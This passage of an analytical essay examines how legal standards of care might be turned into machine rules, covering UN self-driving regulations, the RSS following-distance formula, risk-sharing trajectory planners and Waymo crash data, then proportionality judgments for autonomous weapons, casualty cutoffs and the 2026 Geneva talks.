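The international rules that the Department wants to match come from a United Nations forum on vehicle standards. The forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). These regulations also require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

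Despite the vote, the regulation is still pending as of December 2026 and could take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported an expected wait of about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

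At a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative described the regulation as containing few tests with a fixed passing score and relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after the cars are in use, and a "safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Each manufacturer would explain how it defines and applies the concept, taking account of national differences. It could compare its car with a model of a human driver, use a list of behaviors as Britain plans to, or combine the two. The guidance would not presume that any of these approaches is better than the others.

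Two manufacturers could therefore win approval with different ideas of a careful driver. They can then use new methods that a detailed rule might exclude, but the approving authority has to notice if a manufacturer chooses an easy comparison. The United States supported the UN rules and is also developing its own requirements for how automated cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

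### A following distance from the duty of care

Engineers cannot program a car to keep "safe margins" without choosing a distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a way to calculate one. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and present it as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. The model turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas.

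For following another car, the model assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment, and then it brakes. The gap has to be long enough for the rear car to stop without hitting the front one:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*m*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *t* is its response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, and *b* is the least braking it must then apply. The front car's speed is *u*, and its hardest braking is *m*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

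Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, about 45 mph. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². In that half second, the rear car can cover 10.25 meters and reach 21 meters per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25 meters, so the gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops in 36.75 meters and the minimum gap is 22 meters.

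A car that is closer than the minimum distance must brake at least as hard as *b* until the gap is safe again. If the assumptions hold and the rear car follows this procedure, it provably won't hit the car in front. Anyone with the car's records can check whether it followed the procedure.

But somebody has to choose *b*, and that choice can nearly double the gap. At this speed, 40 meters is a gap of two seconds, which Britain's Highway Code recommends on faster roads in good conditions, and 22 meters is a gap of 1.1 seconds. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at either rate, so both are physically possible. Harder braking is unpleasant for passengers and more likely to surprise the driver behind. A longer gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 meters long and keeps the minimum distance, that number is about 1,590 an hour with the longer gap and 2,670 with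 the shorter one.

The formula makes the open judgment much smaller and easier to see, but doesn't remove it. A regulator can now specify how hard the car may plan to brake, instead of how careful a following driver should be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected regulators to set such values, and accepted that the values could differ between machines and people and between dry and icy roads.

Designers make a similar choice when they assume how hard the front car can brake. If that car could brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap would be 45 meters instead of 40, and the proof would not cover a car that had kept only 40. Designers have to decide which dangers are likely enough to plan for, much as judges decide which risks a careful person would foresee. Once they have decided, the model requires the same gap whether sudden braking is common or very rare, whereas the Hand formula would take that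 probability into account.

### Dividing risk among road users

When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, giving the cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed to divide risk fairly in such situations. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each creates for each person nearby. It chooses one, the car follows it for a moment, and the planner repeats the process.

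The risk to a person is the chance of a collision multiplied by its expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm from American crash records, using the speed and mass of the vehicles, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person was inside a vehicle. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex.

The planner first looks for paths below a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that limit, the car stays behind. The planner considers riskier paths only when no acceptable path exists, and it then ignores comfort and travel time.

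When acceptable paths exist, the planner adds up the costs of risk, discomfort and delay and takes the path with the lowest total. The cost of risk has four parts:

risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × worst harm − *w*₁ × responsibility

Average risk is the mean risk across everyone involved. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. Worst harm is the most serious harm that any collision could cause, however unlikely that collision is.

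Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on one of two paths. The closer path gives the cyclist a risk of 5 in 10,000 and the car's passenger a risk of 1 in 10,000. The wider path gives the cyclist 3.4 and the passenger 3. The average risk is slightly lower on the closer path (3.0 compared with 3.2), but the difference between the two people's risks is much larger (4 compared with 0.4). If average risk and inequality have equal weight and nothing else matters, adding the two figures gives 7 for the closer path and 3.6 for the wider one. The car therefore takes the wider path, which has slightly more total risk but divides it more evenly.

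Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations but did not recommend them. They think society should choose the weights and the maximum risk, and that the right values may differ between countries or even individuals. But if passengers could choose these values, they could move risk onto a cyclist who had no say.

Equal weights also don't give the principles equal influence. The worst-harm term leaves out probability, so it could be hundreds of times larger than the others. The planner shrinks it by raising it to a power, which designers must also choose. A worst harm of 0.5 stays at 0.5 if the power is 1 but shrinks to about 0.001 if the power is 10. Someone who saw only the published weights could badly misjudge what the car would do.

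The responsibility term reduces how much a person's risk counts in the average if that person helped create the danger. Reasons for a reduction include breaking a traffic rule and driving a heavy vehicle, which endangers others more than walking does. The planner also accounts for who had room to avoid the collision, so it would assign responsibility to a driver who runs into the car ahead. The reduction is never total, so everyone's risk always counts somewhat.

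This fits some intuitions about fairness, and it might discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. But it doesn't fit well with due care. Courts often reduce compensation for injured people who were partly at fault, but that doesn't mean drivers may take less care around careless people. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), a bus hit a pedestrian crossing against the lights. Lord Uthwatt said that drivers need not anticipate every kind of folly but must allow for the common kinds. The planner also can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge.

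Researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimized only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk.

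The results for simulated accidents were mostly similar, but the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk estimates. They left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The results therefore support considering other people's risk, but provide no evidence on discounting that risk based on responsibility.

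### Whose view of the risk?

The planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own information. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this isn't enough. For example, a self-driving car might overtake through another driver's blind spot and pull in ahead. The planner may rate the maneuver as safe because it has the car's exact path, but the other driver doesn't know that path, so the maneuver can surprise them and look dangerous.

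Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the earlier planner ignored such differences. This criticism is fair about what each driver can predict but less fair about injuries, because Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm separately for people inside and outside vehicles.

Their own planner can minimize the risk as the car sees it (the egoistic perspective), the risk as other road users would see it (altruistic), or an average of the two (collective). To estimate how others see the risk, the car has to judge how well they can predict its next move. The researchers simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, at merging lanes and on a highway, with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

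Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It barely slowed the car, which covered about 52 meters on average at T-junctions under either setting. The altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer. It also cut the average distance at T-junctions to as little as 46 meters.

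The car could still be assertive under the collective setting. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict what it would do, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they were less sure. Careful human drivers behave similarly, and Britain's draft principle that a car should be predictable has the same aim.

Averaging the two views is still a choice of weights, because it treats a unit of risk to the passenger and a unit of risk to a cyclist as equally bad, as the economic account of reasonable care does. Someone who thinks that people who bring a heavy vehicle onto the road owe more to those who don't would give the cyclist extra weight. The simulation was also limited, since the other road users moved the same way whatever the car did and the researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand. A real car would have to estimate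 how well a cyclist could predict it, and Tolksdorf and colleagues say that models for doing this are still at an early stage.

### What a crash rate proves

Driving on real roads provides evidence that simulations can't. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population.

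These differences are large, but they are relative to human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. Britain's standard is a careful and competent driver, who would have fewer crashes. A fleet with 85% fewer serious crashes than average would easily beat such drivers if they had 60% fewer, but not if they had 90% fewer. The Department concludes only that current fleets seem to do better than an average driver.

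The comparison also comes from American cities. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is not convinced that the results will carry over to London's more complex roads. The committee also heard about cars that hesitated, made unexpected maneuvers or got in the way of emergency services. Delaying an ambulance may cause serious harm that crash rates don't measure.

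Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist at dusk, and its operator replies that its fleet injures 82% fewer cyclists than human drivers do. That record doesn't show that this car took due care, though it is a good reason to allow the fleet on the road and some evidence that the company develops its software carefully. A surgeon with the best record in the hospital can still leave a swab inside a patient. The fleet's few remaining crashes might all come from one fault that the company knew about and could have fixed cheaply, such as failing to recognize bicycles without reflectors. Under the Hand formula, leaving out that fix would be negligent however low the overall injury rate was.

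A high crash rate would not prove that the car was careless in this collision. The cyclist may have swerved so suddenly that no careful driver could have avoided her. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the car detected, when, and what it did next. The UN rules require cars to record safety-relevant data, and the Department expects its list of careful behaviors to help officials judge particular collisions.

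In Britain the cyclist may not have to prove carelessness to be compensated, because a 2018 law generally makes a self-driving car's insurer pay for accidents the car causes. Carelessness still matters if the government is considering a penalty or the insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. Even complete records may not settle whether there was carelessness. If a car ran into the back of another after following it at 25 meters and 45 mph, that distance was long enough under a plan to brake at 6 m/s² but far too short under a plan to brake at 4 m/s². Somebody would still have to decide which plan was reasonable.

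## Can a machine judge proportionality in war?

The law of war sometimes allows an army to bomb a bridge even if it expects to kill people who live nearby. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel never ratified the treaty, but the rule also binds them as customary law. Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial and says it matters more now that armies increasingly fight in densely populated areas.

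The rule applies only to the side effects of attacking a military target, since deliberately attacking civilians is illegal whatever the advantage. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) stresses that commanders must also take precautions before and while they weigh the harm. If bombing the bridge at night would work as well and kill fewer people, they should do that, and then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. The answer depends on what they could expect beforehand, not on how many people the attack actually kills.

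### Harm, advantage and excess

Zając (2023), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, divides the judgment into three tasks that different people, or a person and a machine, can do separately: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive.

Software already helps estimate harm. It can predict whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge would bring down the apartment building beside it. Zając calls this physics, not ethics. That is mostly right, but someone must first decide which harms to count. If the bomb also cuts off a city's electricity, people may die days later because they can't charge a phone to call an ambulance. Zając would count those deaths, but some lawyers think the law doesn't require counting them.

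Military advantage is harder to measure. It consists of ground gained and enemy forces weakened, but the value of either depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a tank matters much more if the tank blocks the main road for next week's offensive. Software can find the tank and simulate what might happen after a strike. Still, Zając points out that commanders can rarely say how many people an attack will save, though they can often estimate how many it will kill.

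People disagree about what counts as excessive even when both sides of the comparison are lives. Zając discusses an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive the Taliban fighters out of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks an army may trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. That ratio would permit the attack if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but not if two mothers with two children each had been inside. Others may doubt that soldiers and civilians should count equally, or that saving one's own troops is the kind of advantage the rule covers. An expert meeting organized by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) devoted a session to how protecting troops bears on proportionality.

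The military lawyer J. D. Wright proposed grading both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, much as Alexy grades constitutional interests. Marginal harm for a substantial advantage is acceptable, and the reverse is excessive. When the grades match, Wright would call the attack proportionate but advise against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając considers this an improvement but notes that commanders then have to argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

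A programmer would therefore have to choose whether a machine may attack in doubtful cases or must hold fire. The law permits an attack unless the harm would be excessive, not merely somewhat greater than the advantage. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack a crime only if the harm would be "clearly" excessive. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that morality requires the opposite default, so soldiers should hold fire unless the attack is clearly proportionate.

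### The reasonable military commander

Lawyers usually measure these judgments against a "reasonable military commander". *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the test as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. As with the reasonable person in negligence law, sincerity is not enough to meet the standard. But actual commanders also want to win and feel loyal to their troops, and Zając cites research suggesting that they tend to exaggerate the military advantage of attacks they favor.

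The standard would give a machine a clear benchmark if competent commanders agreed about proportionality. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether commanders do agree. The researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Participants judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each scenario (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*).

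The experts and officers understood the rule in the abstract and responded to the factors that should matter. The public did not do this well. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. An officer who accepts two civilian deaths for a minor target and four for a major one responds to military advantage as consistently as an officer who accepts 20 and 40. Both understand the rule, but the first gives civilians much more protection. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, so a system that imitated one group would make different decisions from one that imitated the other.

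People who disagree about whether five deaths are too many may still agree that 500 are, so the study doesn't show that every case is open. It also measured answers to written scenarios, not decisions in combat. But its findings are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to train or test a machine on expert answers, because those answers vary widely and the experts have no agreed way to choose among them. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article, raises doubts about whether such experts can give soldiers practical guidance. It proposes looking at the rule through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character instead of a formula. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would concentrate on how an army reaches its decision and how it investigates civilian harm afterward.

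### Three ways to use an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Zając thinks software without a human level of understanding cannot judge whether harm is excessive. Language models can now produce long arguments about whether a strike would be excessive, but the models' judgment is hard to test because experts disagree. Zając proposes avoiding the difficulty by having people make the judgment in advance or by making it unnecessary.

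One option is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians. If an attack can't harm civilians, nobody has to decide how much harm is excessive. Zając thinks this condition holds in almost all air combat, most naval combat and some fighting in deserts, jungles and polar regions. A machine can also take precautions that would be too dangerous for soldiers, such as letting the enemy shoot first.

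The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objected that such tight restrictions would make autonomous weapons a pointless expense. Zając replies that armies want these weapons especially for air and naval warfare, where the restrictions matter least. The harder problem is knowing that an area is empty of civilians. A fishing boat can drift into a naval zone, and people fleeing a town may cross a desert. The restriction works like a cautious default, but it avoids the tradeoff only while the commander's information is right, or if the weapon can recognize civilians and hold fire.

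**A commander could judge each target beforehand.** A commander might decide that destroying a railway bridge would justify at most five civilian deaths, and authorize an attack within the next 12 hours. The weapon would estimate the civilian deaths when it arrived and turn back if the estimate exceeded five. This is referral in advance, because the commander makes the tradeoff and the machine only compares two numbers. Zając argues that human pilots already carry out strikes on similar terms. A pilot might underestimate the harm out of a wish to see the mission succeed, a motive the machine would lack.

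A proportionality judgment can go out of date. A railway bridge will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the center of the enemy's defenses may lose its importance within an hour. Zając would set an expiry time for each target, and says that a weapon acting on old orders is no different from a pilot who has lost radio contact. But Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, and the comparison is a little too generous to the weapon here. It could detect extra civilians near the bridge, but a pilot might also notice that the enemy had already blown the bridge up. Where communications allow, the weapon could send its estimate to the commander and wait for an answer.

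**Commanders could set an acceptable level of harm for each type of target.** They can't judge targets individually if they don't know which ones the weapon will find. Zając therefore suggests that they decide every few days how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying, say, a tank in a particular sector. Critics call this putting a "price tag" on targets. The proposal combines referral with commensuration, since people choose the acceptable number of deaths and the machine applies it to cases they have never seen.

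Suppose the limit is two deaths per tank. The weapon may attack a tank beside a farmhouse if it expects 1.5 deaths, but not if it expects three. The limit stays the same even if the tank is blocking an important road, so Zając expects the weapon to be more cautious than a human crew. This is true only if the limit is based on the least valuable tank in the sector. If it is based on the average, the weapon will sometimes kill civilians to destroy a tank of below-average value, and a broken-down tank that the weapon mistakes for a working one may be worth almost nothing. The limit also treats one or two almost certain deaths the same as a 10% chance of killing 15 people sheltering in a cellar, since either could produce an estimate of 1.5.

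Several lawyers reject the whole idea. Marcus Wagner says nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar station at a given moment is worth, and Louise Doswald-Beck says nobody can state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that there is no exact figure but thinks reasonable people can set bounds. He says that in most circumstances killing one civilian to destroy a tank isn't excessive, but killing 100 is. But a weapon needs a single limit, and Statman and colleagues' results suggest that commanders would disagree about where between one and 100 to set it. A commander who wanted to follow Haque's stricter default would choose a number near the bottom of that range.

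Amoroso objects that price tags trivialize the judgment by making it merely quantitative. Zając compares price tags to the formulas that decided who got COVID vaccines first, which few people thought a local doctor should replace with intuition. The comparison supports consistency, but a vaccine formula divides a benefit among members of one public, who can complain to their own government. The people in the farmhouse would bear the harm of an attack without having any say over the limit, and they would gain nothing from the tank's destruction unless the attackers were fighting on their behalf.

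### Casualty cutoffs

Armies have set numbers of this kind for human commanders. Dorsey describes the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths tied to the anticipated advantage of a strike. If the estimated number of deaths is below the cutoff, an officer may be able to approve the strike without asking anyone more senior. The United States has used such values, and so have its allies in coalition operations such as the campaign against Islamic State.

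The Israeli military reportedly also used a cutoff in Gaza. In an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* that Dorsey quotes, an unnamed operator said that officers did not need special permission to bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike would kill up to 20 civilians. The operator added that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The Israeli military rejected such claims that month. It said that its procedures required it to assess the advantage and the expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it did not make these assessments by category.

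A cutoff can be used in two ways. It can determine who decides, so that a general decides about a strike expected to kill six people and a colonel decides about one expected to kill four. The colonel must still ask whether four deaths would be excessive for that target. Or the cutoff can determine what is acceptable, so that any strike below it is allowed. The law requires a judgment about each attack, so the second use is compatible with the law only if someone has already made that judgment. Dorsey worries that in practice commanders use the number in place of judgment and merely "rubber-stamp" the result.

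Faster targeting makes this worse. If the cutoff is five expected deaths, junior officers can approve ten strikes a day that are each expected to kill four people, for a total of 40 deaths. If AI finds targets ten times as fast, the total rises to 400 a day, and still no strike needs the general's approval. Each strike might be proportionate when judged alone, but under the same cutoff junior officers would go from deciding a manageable share of the killing to deciding nearly all of it.

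### Does software crowd out judgment?

Most military AI in this area advises people rather than firing weapons. Dorsey accepts that these decision-support systems can help protect civilians but argues that they encourage commanders to treat proportionality as arithmetic. A commander who first sees an estimate of three deaths may stay close to that figure when new information suggests ten. Staff who receive long lists of targets may skip checks, and officers who usually follow the software may lose the ability to judge without it. The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work Dorsey cites, argues that a system recommending whether an attack is proportionate doesn't carry out the legal reasoning the rule requires.

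Dorsey mostly identifies risks and doesn't measure how often they occur in targeting. Studies of other officials, such as judges setting bail, do show that a recommendation can change decisions. But a program can report that a strike will probably kill between two and twelve people, which may tell a commander more than an officer's confident guess of five, so Dorsey goes too far in suggesting that algorithms leave no room for uncertainty.

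The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics compare machines with an unrealistic human who sees accurately and reasons without fear or anger. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human judgment protects civilians simply because it is human. It is more convincing for identifying targets and estimating harm, where a machine can be shown to make fewer mistakes, than for judging whether civilian harm is excessive, where people don't agree on what counts as a mistake. A machine set to accept up to 20 civilian deaths could apply that limit perfectly and still kill more civilians than a frightened soldier who would have stopped at two.

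*Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) considers the earlier decision of whether and how a state may use force to defend itself. "Proportionality" has a different meaning here. The scale and effects of the whole response must be justified by the purpose of defending against the attack. Necessity requires that the state had no reasonable alternative to force. A state could meet both requirements and still carry out a disproportionate strike on one bridge.

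Roscini thinks that AI may help detect an incoming attack but that necessity and proportionality depend too much on context to translate easily into code. Even if they could be coded, he argues, using AI to judge them would bring as many challenges as advantages. The coding problem is smaller for language models, which can work from the legal terms in ordinary language. Roscini also distinguishes between systems that describe, predict and recommend. This distinction is useful for individual strikes too, because a recommendation to attack, like a recommendation on bail, already contains a tradeoff.

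### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments could settle some of this by treaty, but in November 2026 they put off the decision. A week-long conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on the 21st with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general and many countries had wanted a commitment to binding rules. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

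Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. Løvold works with Lex International, a group that favors a treaty. Løvold reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone by 3:30 a.m. An earlier draft suggested that the new instrument would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only where necessary.

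States could still usefully clarify existing law by saying which indirect deaths count, whether commanders may set limits for whole classes of target, and how long such a limit stays valid. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Zając quotes, hoped that autonomous weapons would oblige states to agree on how to calculate proportionality. The Geneva decision does not settle what the instrument will contain, so for now each army that deploys such a weapon chooses its own limits.
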